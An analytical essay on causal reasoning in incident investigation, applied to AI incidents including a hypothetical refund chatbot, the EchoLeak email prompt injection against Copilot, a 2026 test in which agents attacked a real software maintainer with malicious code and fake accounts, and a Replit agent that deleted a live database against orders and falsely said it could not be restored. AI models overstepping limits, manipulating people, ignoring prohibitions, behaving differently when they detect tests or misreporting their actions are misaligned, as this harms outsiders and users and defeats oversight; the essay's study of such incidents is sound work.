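Legal theorists have proposed a fix, the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the harm. Each of the merging fires therefore counts as a cause. If one fire had burned everything before the other arrived, only the first would count.

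This seems right about the past, but it can be a poor guide to what to fix. Suppose the shop's website still has an old page offering refunds on opened goods, and the chatbot would have quoted that page if it hadn't invented a rule. The old page played no part in the incident, so it wasn't a cause. But if the shop retrains the model and leaves the page up, the next customer will get the same promise.

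Courts mostly treat failures to act differently. When two people each fail to prevent a harm, and either failure alone would have let it happen, usually neither is liable. Suppose the shop skipped the refund test, but the refunds team would have been too busy to read the results anyway. Each would be excused because of the other's failure. An incident team that followed this rule would fix neither problem, even if the rule makes sense in court.

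Counterfactuals are also hard to prove and often vague. The encyclopedia discusses a sailor who falls off a tug and drowns after somebody has destroyed the life preserver. Even if the preserver had been there, nobody might have thought to throw it, or it might not have reached him. The claim that a human reviewer would have caught the refund promise has the same weakness. One analyst may imagine an experienced employee checking ten messages an hour and another a tired temp checking 400, so they could disagree about the cause even if they agree on every fact.

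### Picking one cause out of many

Naming "the" cause requires another rule for choosing among the factors that pass the counterfactual test. The philosopher David Lewis declined to study such choices, calling the rules behind them "principles of invidious discrimination". But psychologists have since found that people choose in fairly regular ways, and Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* reviews their experiments.

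In one scenario, a secretary keeps pens on her desk that staff are allowed to take and professors are not. A staff member and a professor each take one, and she has no pen left when she needs to write down an important message. She would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one, but people agree more strongly that the professor caused the problem than that the staff member did.

People also favour the unusual factor when nobody has broken a rule. In another experiment, people watched animations in which a third ball went through a gate only if two other balls both hit it. Blockers usually stopped one of the two balls and let the other through. When both got through, people overwhelmingly said the third ball went through the gate because of the one that was usually blocked. When either ball would have been enough, people instead chose the one that usually got through.

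Duties also affect whom people blame. If some plants die because nobody watered them, people blame the gardener and not the Queen, although the plants would have lived if either had watered them. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that norms shape such judgments by affecting which counterfactuals seem relevant. It is easy to imagine the gardener watering the plants because the gardener was supposed to.

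Similarly, each of the three people who investigated the refund promise seems to have chosen the factor that departed from what they thought should happen. The engineer expects software to follow the shop's policy, so the made-up rule stands out. The head of support expects a person to approve payments, and the auditor expects a test before a launch.

Woodward argues that choosing the unusual factor as the cause is useful because it often identifies a good place to intervene. Somebody who wants to start a fire in a dry forest needs a match, since the dry leaves will be there anyway. But the unusual factor isn't always the easiest to change. Lightning is rare too, and nobody can do much about it. In an AI company, unlucky wording in a model's output may be the rare event, while the lack of human review is normal and much easier to change.

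Choosing the unusual factor as the cause can hide a dangerous routine. In the Tempe crash, the operator's phone use broke a rule, while having operators work alone had been Uber's normal practice for about five months. This difference may partly explain why the NTSB named the operator in its probable cause, but it doesn't show that the choice was wrong.

Woodward points out that once somebody has specified the question, the choice of a cause can be perfectly objective. "Which factor broke a rule?" and "Which factor could the shop change most cheaply?" may have different answers, and a report can get either wrong. A report can mislead readers when it names a single cause without specifying which question it answers.

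### Where to stop asking why

An analyst also has to decide how far back to trace the causes of an incident. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, points out that finding the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a practical and often tacit stop rule. The software engineer John Allspaw, in his 2014 Kitchen Soap blog post *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)*, quotes Nancy Leveson's list of reasons analysts stop. They may have reached a familiar kind of event, a broken rule, or something they can fix. They may also have run out of information or found a politically acceptable cause.

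Leveson also cites Rasmussen's suggestion that analysts often stop tracing causes at an operator's action because it is hard to continue "through" a human. Analysts could stop at an AI model's error for the same reason. "The model hallucinated" is a familiar explanation, and few companies that use a chatbot can say much about why it hallucinated.

Ladkin requires analysts to state their stop rule. Two analysts can then report different root causes without contradicting each other, and a reader can see why they differ.

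Many software teams use a simpler method, the "five whys", which comes from Toyota's factories. The analyst asks why the problem happened, then asks why that cause occurred, and repeats this until there are about five answers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) now has an AI assistant that leads engineers through the questions. AWS's *Using 5 Whys analysis in incident reports* gives the example of an online shop whose customers see error messages. The shop's application can't connect to its database because the database has run out of connections. A batch job had opened many connections and left them open because its error handling didn't close them. Nobody had noticed this because the company's code reviews don't check for it.

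The same chain leads to different lessons depending on where the analyst stops.

| Last question answered | Root cause reported | Likely lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Second why | The database ran out of connections | Allow more connections and add an alarm |
| Fourth why | The job's error handling left connections open | Correct the job |
| Fifth why | Code reviews had no check for this | Change the review checklist |

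AWS stops at the fifth why and names inadequate code review standards as the root cause. In its guide, AWS tells engineers to continue past the first technical failure until they reach "systemic or process causes". This is often good advice, but someone who counted the root causes in a thousand such reports would find many process failures, partly because engineers were told to look for them. The new checklist also wouldn't correct the batch job that is already running.

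*The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) argues that hospitals should stop using the technique to investigate incidents. Card's example is a patient who gets another patient's medicine. One chain of whys ends with a badly designed label printer, which had jammed and left the patient without a wristband. A second ends with the hospital's belief that printers aren't critical to safety. A third starts with two patients with similar names in one room, goes through a norovirus outbreak among the nurses, and ends with a culture of "just get the job done".

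Card's full diagram of the incident has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes, so an analyst who finds one or two root causes has identified less than 3% of the possible targets. That figure is a little unfair, because it gives a trivial cause the same weight as a serious one, and no hospital could act on all 75. Card also constructed the three chains to make his point, so they show that teams could easily disagree but not how often they do.

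His objection to always acting on the last why is more convincing. If staff couldn't give any medicine without first scanning the patient's wristband, the hospital would probably prevent most such errors, whatever had gone wrong with the printer. A team that always acts on the last of the five whys would never add this safeguard, because it belongs at the start of the chain.

Even an accurate chain can lead to a bad recommendation. Trainers like to tell how officials protected a Washington monument by following a chain of whys to the midges that its lights attracted at dusk. Card reports that turning the lights on an hour later did reduce the midges by about 85%. But tourists who had driven hundreds of miles to take photographs complained every day, and the lights went back to the earlier time.

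AWS partly answers Card's objection by letting engineers split a chain into branches. In another of its examples, one branch leads to software that couldn't read a new label format, and the other to tests that didn't include the upgrade. Branching is an improvement on a single chain, but the engineers still have to decide where to split the chain and where to end each branch.

### A lesson that failed a year later

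Hospitals use the five whys as one of several techniques in root cause analysis, a general name for structured investigations of why an incident happened. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes eight problems with how hospitals carry out these investigations. The first is the name, which implies that there is a single root cause to find.

In one real case, a surgical team put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The surgeon had brought the right lens into the room, and an assistant had brought the wrong one. The investigators blamed the presence of two lenses and a failure to double-check. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster about double checks and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received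 the wrong lens, which this time the surgeon had chosen.

The protocol was based on the counterfactual that the right lens would have been implanted if the surgeon had been responsible for choosing it. The second incident showed that this arrangement could fail too. The protocol may still have been useful, because the hospital might have had three such errors without it. But the investigators could have asked beforehand how often surgeons pick the wrong lens.

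Several of the other problems affect which cause investigators choose. Investigators work to a deadline (60 days in Britain and 45 in the United States) and often belong to the organisation they are investigating. Peerally and colleagues write that investigators may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", leaving out any cause that the hospital would find too hard to deal with. They also tend to recommend weak remedies, such as reminders. Estimates of the share of recommendations that hospitals carry out range from 45% to 70%.

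Some causes also lie outside the organisation. A hospital can't redesign a manufacturer's equipment, so its investigators may look for something its own staff could have done differently. Companies that rent an AI model from a supplier are in a similar position. If the refund shop can't retrain the model, its investigators have a reason to end their search at the missing human review, even if the supplier could have fixed the problem for thousands of shops at once.

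Peerally and colleagues still call root cause analysis a promising approach. They want professional investigators, more analysis across multiple incidents, and checks on whether remedies work. Their article argues from other research rather than testing the method itself, and much of what they criticise is poor practice that better training might improve.

### "Had they done X"

Some safety researchers object to counterfactuals altogether. Johan Bergström, who leads a master's programme in safety at Lund University, does so in a video that Adaptive Capacity Labs transcribed. His example is the NTSB's report on Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed on the runway at San Francisco in July 2013. The investigators wrote that the crew noticed the plane was too low and too slow but did not abandon the landing until it was below 100 feet, when it could no longer climb away.

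Bergström argues that sentences about what the pilots didn't do describe a parallel universe, and that an investigator who writes them is no longer studying what the pilots did or why it made sense to them. Sidney Dekker draws much the same contrast in a passage quoted on the blog Kitchen Soap.

Bergström also warns about normative language and mechanistic reasoning. Normative language judges people while appearing to describe them. The report says that the pilots "mismanaged" their descent, which criticizes the descent without explaining what the pilots were trying to do. It also says that the flight attendants acted "appropriately", and Bergström objects to such praise for the same reason. In mechanistic reasoning, investigators rule out the parts that worked, such as the engines and the air traffic controllers, until only a broken part remains, usually a person. Bergström prefers a systemic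 model, which doesn't require a broken part.

Normative language is easy to fix. "The crew left the autopilot in this mode" is more useful than "the crew mismanaged the autopilot", and to write the first, an investigator must find out what the mode was.

The objection to counterfactuals goes too far, because every recommendation depends on one. Nobody would recommend a safeguard without believing that it would have helped, or would help next time. Bergström sensibly suggests studying how automation surprises pilots, but the research could prevent crashes only if pilots would act differently with less surprising automation. He also uses a counterfactual himself when he says that an action wouldn't have happened if it hadn't made sense at the time.

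Dekker (2017) says in *The Field Guide* that accidents result from several factors, each necessary and only jointly sufficient, and have no root cause. Calling a factor necessary means that the accident wouldn't have happened without it, so Dekker's account also relies on counterfactual reasoning.

Counterfactuals don't have to focus on the people closest to the accident. According to one of the sentences Bergström criticises, the pilot would probably have switched off a certain instrument if the airline, Asiana, had not allowed an informal practice of leaving it on. Bergström admits at the end of the video that he cherry-picked, showing only 8 of the report's 30 conclusions.

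Bergström is right that a counterfactual can't replace an explanation. "The crew should have abandoned the landing" doesn't explain why they continued, and an airline that doesn't know why can't tell whether more training would help. He would also be right to distrust a report in which every counterfactual is about the pilots. But these objections concern counterfactuals that investigators haven't tested or have chosen selectively.

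Ladkin describes Why-Because Analysis, a method that makes the counterfactuals explicit. The analyst draws an arrow from one factor to another only if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. The analyst then checks whether the factors leading to each event were together enough to produce it, adds more if they weren't, and must clearly label any assumptions. The method makes selective counterfactuals easier to spot, but the analyst still has to judge whether each one is true.

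### Replaying an AI system

The Asiana pilots could not repeat their flight without remembering the crash, but investigators can sometimes come close to such a repeat with an AI system. In a replay, they run the system again from the recorded starting conditions, with or without a change, to see whether it behaves the same way. The UK AI Security Institute has replayed an incident from one of its own tests. Paeth and colleagues observe that most AI incidents are not unique, irreproducible events, so many may suit this approach.

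Suppose the refund shop saved the conversation, the chatbot's instructions and settings, and the documents it could consult, and can still run the same version of the model. An engineer replays the conversation 20 times from just before the promise. The model's output is partly random, so the replays differ, and the chatbot promises a refund in 12 of them. She then adds a safeguard that makes the chatbot look up the refund policy before answering. In another 20 replays, it promises a refund in 3.

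The rate of false promises fell from 0.60 to 0.15, a difference of 0.45. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives:

0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.18 to 0.72

Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the safeguard's true effect could be modest or very large.

The shop may also want to know whether the safeguard would have prevented the original promise. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the relevant quantity the probability of necessity. As Woodward defines it, this is the probability that the effect would have been absent without the cause, given that both in fact occurred. Here the cause is the lack of a safeguard. The replays give a minimum value:

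probability of necessity ≥ (rate without safeguard − rate with safeguard) / rate without safeguard = (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.75

To see why, imagine 100 conversations in which the model's random choices are fixed in advance, so that each can run once without the safeguard and once with it. Suppose 60 end in a false promise without the safeguard and 15 do with it. At most 15 of the original 60 still end in a false promise, so the safeguard prevents at least 45 of them, or 75%. It prevents more than 45 if some of the 15 would have gone well without it. The customer's conversation ended in a false promise, so the chance that the safeguard would have prevented it is at least 75%.

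This reasoning assumes that the original conversation was a typical example of the replays without the safeguard, that the safeguard was the only difference between the two sets of replays, and that the true rates are 60% and 15%. Twenty replays of each kind are too few to establish those rates. Allowing for chance, the minimum could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.92. With 200 replays of each kind and the same rates, that range would narrow to about 0.65 to 0.82.

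The figure of 0.75 is not a share of the blame, because the figures for different factors can add up to more than 1. Suppose the chatbot's instructions also included a line about keeping customers happy, and deleting that line reduced the false promises to 2 in 20. The minimum for the line would be 0.83, bringing the total to 1.58. Both factors could easily have been necessary. The shop can't determine from the replays which one to call the cause, so it still has to choose a rule, such as picking the factor that is cheaper to change or whose change has fewer side effects.

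An engineer can also report replays selectively. If the true rate of false promises is 60%, a useless change has about a 6% chance of producing 8 or fewer false promises in 20 replays. An engineer who tries ten useless changes has about a 44% chance of finding at least one that looks this good. She should decide in advance which changes to test, report them all, and repeat the most promising one with new replays. She should also test some changes together, because fixing the model alone might appear to do nothing if the old refund page is still on the website.

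### When a replay misleads

The supplier may have replaced the model since the incident. A replay with the new version can show whether the shop still has a problem, but it is weak evidence about what would have prevented the incident. If the new version never makes the promise, the engineer might wrongly conclude that the incident was a fluke. The engineer could make the same mistake with the original version by running too few replays, because a failure that occurs 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 replays.

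Missing context can cause a similar mistake. Perhaps the customer had chatted with the shop the day before, and the chatbot could see that conversation but the engineer can't. Public records are rarely complete enough to fill such gaps, so outsiders can seldom run a faithful replay.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In a replay, the chatbot might notice an order number that doesn't exist or a date that doesn't match the documents. If this made it more careful, the false promises might fall to 2 in 20 without the safeguard and 1 in 20 with it, and the engineer could no longer tell whether the safeguard worked. If the chatbot recognised the test only when the safeguard was present, the safeguard would look more effective than it was. Removing these clues helps, but the engineer can't be sure of having found them all.

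Replaying an incident could also bias the lessons drawn from it. An engineer can test a change to the model's instructions in an afternoon, but can't rerun the meeting at which a manager decided to launch the chatbot. If companies trust only the counterfactuals they can replay, their reports will tend to recommend technical fixes, even when the launch process mattered more.

They can test some of the others with more effort. To test the head of support's idea, the shop could mix the 12 false promises from the replays into several hundred ordinary messages and see how many a reviewer catches at normal working speed. To test the auditor's idea, it could ask someone on another company's refunds team who has never heard of the incident to write a launch test for a shopping chatbot. The engineer could then run it on the version the shop launched. If the test includes no question about opened headphones,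 a stricter launch process might not have prevented the promise either.

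## Explaining what an AI agent did

Unlike the shop's chatbot, which could only write messages, an AI agent can also run code, buy things or log in to websites, and it can take hundreds of such actions before anyone checks them. If an agent does harm, one investigator may attribute the harm to the agent's own tendencies, another to its instructions and tools, and another to the organisation that deployed it.

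### A scheme for agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups, including system factors and contextual factors. System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one job to the next, including its training data, its developer's standing instructions and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). The paper gives GPT-4o's sycophancy as an example. Contextual factors are specific to a particular job, such as a vague request from the user, a tool more powerful than the job requires, or a web page containing an attacker's instructions.

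Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent handled the job. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation), fail to realise that subscribers need to be billed regularly (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out the error handling (action).

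Investigators need different evidence for system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. A log of changes to the system can reveal a system factor, while a record of the agent's tools and their state helps identify contextual factors. For cognitive errors, the most useful evidence is often the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, although it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Public incident databases contain almost none of this evidence, and developers may not keep it for long either. In 2025, Anthropic's default retention period was 30 days.

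The worked example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers found that an attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information. Microsoft then fixed the weakness. The system factor was scaffolding that neither caught the malicious instructions nor blocked the output, and the contextual factor was the attacker's email. Ezell and colleagues suggest two possible cognitive errors. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden instructions from the user's, or it may have identified them and followed them anyway.

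Public information can't settle whether the model could tell who was giving the instructions. This affects the remedy, because labelling every piece of text with its source might help a model that can't tell but would do little for one that can and obeys anyway.

The scheme covers organisations in much less detail. Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS, the aviation method whose top level is the organisation, as an example of practice in safety-critical industries, but their own list of factors has no level for management, commercial pressure or regulation. Suppose a company skipped a security review of its email assistant to launch before a competitor, and no law required the review. An investigator using the scheme would record weak filtering as a system factor. The documents Ezell and colleagues ask for might show that the review was missing, but not that a manager had cancelled it to save two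 weeks.

Ezell and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive. An engineer who has to fix the filter tomorrow may not need to know about the competitor, but a regulator would.

### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, had an incident in July 2026 during a cybersecurity exercise in which several models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

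XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model tried permitted approaches, failed, and turned to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

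Early accounts differed over who had done this. Willison (2026) wrote that it was "the UK government's AI Security Institute who accidentally attacked other companies". The Record began with an agent "built by Anthropic" that had acted "without human instruction". Both descriptions are defensible, but readers of Willison's account would probably want AISI to change its tests, while readers of The Record would probably want Anthropic to change its model.

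There is good evidence that the test's design contributed to the behaviour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Some tasks were also misconfigured, because the instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Cyber Daily reports that AISI thought this had "pushed" the models towards more transgressive solutions. AISI also hadn't told the models not to manipulate real people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

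There is also good evidence that the model itself contributed. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other models. This comparison is rough, since the models may not have faced the same mix of tasks, but the conditions alone can't easily explain a gap that large.

### What AISI and Anthropic asked

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm however the models behave. It then discusses "an additional dimension", alignment failures, in which a model fails to act as intended and respect its limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what the model's conduct reveals about its alignment.

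Both analyses therefore began with a question about the model. Neither question leads naturally to asking why AISI's standard practice was to leave internet access on, or who had approved it. AISI did address its own security in its August report and a later post about safer test environments, but a reader of only the two October analyses would draw too many lessons about Mythos 5 and too few about running tests.

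What each organisation emphasised doesn't simply follow from its interests. AISI had already admitted that its test contributed, though it had a reason to blame the model. Anthropic had a reason to blame the test but called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

However, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two groups, like the Swedish hospital and its regulators, weren't fully independent. They worked closely together and discussed their findings during the investigation.

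### What the replays found

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was still unsure in August how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". If Mythos 5 had simply mistaken a real person for part of the exercise, correcting the mistake should have stopped the agent.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI with replays. A model can take in only so much text, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces its full record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI system simulating the internet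 so that nobody could be hurt. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Mistaken identity therefore can't be the whole explanation. The replays support the second of the two possibilities that Ezell and colleagues left open for Copilot, namely that the model had the relevant information and went ahead anyway.

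The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues stress that even this instruction didn't reliably stop Mythos 5, and they are right to worry, since 3 in 25 is a high rate for ignoring an explicit ban on hurting someone. But the instruction cut the rate from 100% to 12%, while 16 statements of fact had not lowered it. A test designer could fairly conclude that a plain prohibition is easy to add and prevents most attacks.

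Other runs are a reason not to rely on prohibitions. According to XenoSpectrum, ten of the original Mythos 5 runs had the faulty instructions that ruled out the intended solution, and the model tried the forbidden route anyway in seven of them. The model may be more likely to obey a ban that leaves another way to finish the task.

The replays differ from the original run in their wording and starting point. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral wording, so their replays can't show how much the misleading words contributed in July. The replays also began late, when the model was about to submit the code. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of part of the evidence, recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The 100% figure may therefore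 be a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do if someone corrected it at the start.

### A mistake or "motivated reasoning"?

Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at why Mythos 5 kept describing the maintainer as simulated. They collected 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared in the model's answers. The most common argument, found in 90% of answers, was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such a file. In 12% of answers, the model treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world around it was artificial.

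They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached the conclusion that let it finish its task, whatever the evidence. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

That last point is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was real, so a model could support the right answer with valid arguments but the wrong one only with bad arguments. A model that was merely confused would show much the same pattern. A stronger test would use a task that Mythos 5 could finish only if the maintainer were real. If the bad arguments then favoured "real", the model would be reasoning toward whichever answer let it finish the task. If they still favoured "simulated", the model would just be too ready to think it was in a simulation.

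Another result supports the researchers' reading more strongly. As Mythos 5 continued the attack, it more often described the maintainer as simulated, although nothing it had found supported this.

A model's chain of thought can mislead an investigator who relies on it. Anthropic found that its monitoring would probably have missed one of its earlier incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made the action look acceptable. An analyst who copied the model's stated reason into a report ("the agent believed the target was simulated") could make the same error.

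### One model or all of them?

To find out whether the July run was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with an opportunity to attack an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
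| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Six of the eight models did it at least once, which suggests that something about these exercises prompts it. But the exercises were the same for every model, so they can't explain why Mythos 5 did it 60% of the time and Mythos 5.1 almost never. Both the situation and the model matter, and quoting only one of these comparisons can make either look like the cause.

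The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated in its chain of thought that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model still overstepped more often than earlier OpenAI models.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the low figures for its newer models, but AISI says it can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 said it might be in a test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer models said this much more often. Comparing only the runs in which no model mentioned a test would help a little, but logs of real work would be better evidence because a model could recognise a test without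 writing it down.

Anthropic has also revised its view of its own earlier incidents. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Forkast reports that Anthropic described the events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That was a reasonable first reading because, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it. But according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's later investigation found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated. Anthropic's explanation therefore moved from the test's set-up towards the model, the opposite direction from OpenAI's second explanation of GPT-4o, which added the launch process to an account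 of training.

Each document's recommendations follow from the causes it examines. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI began building real-time monitoring and finer controls on network access after its August report, and that open internet access is no longer its standard practice. In its first public response, Anthropic also focused on testing and called for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

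The October report by Järviniemi and colleagues instead recommends research into whether training rewards models for convenient false conclusions. It also advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. OpenAI has found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real work, so they may be false.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing what looked like an empty database. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, which turned out to be wrong.

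Many people thought the agent had gone rogue. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones, make it easier to restore data, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

Masad's remedies address the incident as a failure of permissions, which seems right for the lost data. Lemkin had banned changes in conversation, but nothing in the software enforced the ban, so the live database was safe only if the agent followed instructions every time. The agent had more access than its task needed, which is a contextual factor in Ezell and colleagues' framework. If the live database had been out of reach, the data would have survived whether the programmer was a rogue agent, a confused one or a careless human.

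The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he could, so it would be less accurate to say that the backups failed than that the agent misinformed him. A company that concluded it needed more backups would be fixing something that had worked. With a clear "restore" button, Lemkin wouldn't have had to rely on the agent's word.

Separating the databases doesn't settle whether the agent itself was faulty. Lemkin also complained that it had invented data and repeatedly ignored his instructions. An agent like that could still give a customer false test results without touching a live database. One user's account isn't enough to calculate how often this happens, but Replit could have measured it by giving the agent a dummy database and the same ban on changes, running it several hundred times, and counting how often it broke the ban or misreported what it had done.

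### Should investigators use mental words?

The words "panicked", "rogue", "dishonesty" and "motivated reasoning" all suggest that an agent has a mind of some kind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) warns against reading too much into such behaviour. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers often relied on striking anecdotes, credited the animals with human traits, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. The paper argues that research on scheming has similar faults.

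Their warning applies well to "panicked". Language models learn from human writing, in which people who have made a terrible mistake often say they panicked, so the agent's explanation may be no more than a likely thing to write in the circumstances. An investigator could test this by replaying the task with and without the apparently empty database. If the agent deleted data only when the database looked empty, then its appearance affected what the agent did, and "panicked" would be a loose name for a real pattern that the investigator could describe without using the word.

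"Dishonesty" is harder to judge because it depends on whether the model believed the maintainer was real. Lying to a character in a game isn't normally dishonest. The replays weaken that excuse, since Mythos 5 kept attacking at points where, if asked, it would have said the target was real. But an answer to a separate question doesn't prove what guided the model's actions. Järviniemi and colleagues note that both their main sources, the chain of thought and the model's answers, come from the model under investigation.

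An incident report that avoids mental words altogether can leave out the model's tendencies. A purely technical report on the July incident could accurately list open internet access, disabled safeguards, a faulty task and a misleading summary. But an engineer who corrected all four would still have a model that tried to attack outsiders in 60% of a varied set of simulations, which the report would not mention. The next customer, with a different network and a different task, needs to know about that tendency more than about AISI's settings.

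Investigators can describe a tendency without claiming that the agent feels or wants anything, just as engineers call glass brittle because it breaks under many kinds of stress. Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in behaviour and say that the term doesn't imply a human-like mental state. The statement "Mythos 5 tends to continue an attack after receiving evidence that the target is real" is more useful than "Mythos 5 is dishonest", because it describes what the model does and when, and another laboratory could check it.

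If an agent's conduct persists when researchers change the wording, the tools and the target, and other models behave differently in the same situation, a tendency of the model is the better explanation. The situation is the better explanation when nearly every model does the same thing, or when one small correction stops it. To claim that an agent attacked *in order to* finish its task, researchers would also want a control in which attacking didn't help. If the model attacked just as often in that control, the claim would be wrong, even if its chain of thought sounded purposeful.

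By these standards, the evidence for a tendency in Mythos 5 is fairly strong within cybersecurity exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues tested the model only in those exercises, so their results don't establish that it would deceive people during other tasks, such as booking a flight.

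## Practices proposed for learning from AI incidents

AISI's researchers could test explanations of the July attack because they had the agent's summary and could run the model again. Most organisations investigating an AI incident have less evidence and less time. Safety researchers and incident specialists have proposed several practices for these organisations, each addressing a distortion found in real investigations.

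There seems to be no study showing that any of these practices reduces later AI incidents. The closest result comes from cybersecurity and concerns a duty to report, not a way of analysing reports. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares incident reporting in nine American industries, cites a finding that identity-theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The companies may have taken more care because they feared exposure, so the fall doesn't show that anybody learned from the reports.

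### Write the account before choosing labels

People who start from a list of causes tend to find the causes on that list. An investigator can reduce this effect by writing down what happened before choosing categories. Sidhu and colleagues use this order in the reporting template they proposed in July 2026. Reporters first describe what the system did, under the instruction "Avoid causal explanations", and give suspected contributing factors only at the end.

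At the refund shop, an employee might write that the chatbot promised a refund on opened headphones, that the shop's policy doesn't allow one, and that no employee saw the promise before the customer mailed the headphones. This account leaves more questions open than "the model hallucinated" does. But the template still focuses the account on the chatbot, because reporters must describe what *the system* "did or failed to do". A better account would start with the decision to launch the chatbot.

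A bare sequence of events can also mislead. In the building-site experiment, readers of a sequential report aimed more of their recommendations at the workers than readers of the other two reports did. The account should therefore describe the conditions people were working in, preferably in their own words.

The evidence for this practice is indirect. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* draws on an analysis of more than 60,000 safety reports from primary care, and credits structured analysis of the free text with much of its value. That is a good reason to keep the text, but it doesn't show that the order of writing and coding matters. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same evidence, having one write first and the other code first, and comparing the factors they find. The practice's main drawback is reading time, which is small for one incident and large for thousands.

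### Allow several labels and "unknown"

Analyses still commonly give each incident a single label. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 reported incidents involving children and assigns each a primary failure mode, defined as the failure that "most proximally contributed". This rule favours the last failure before the harm. In the paper's case studies, however, the decisive control sometimes lies in what the model will produce, sometimes in the design of the interaction, and sometimes with the institution that deployed the system.

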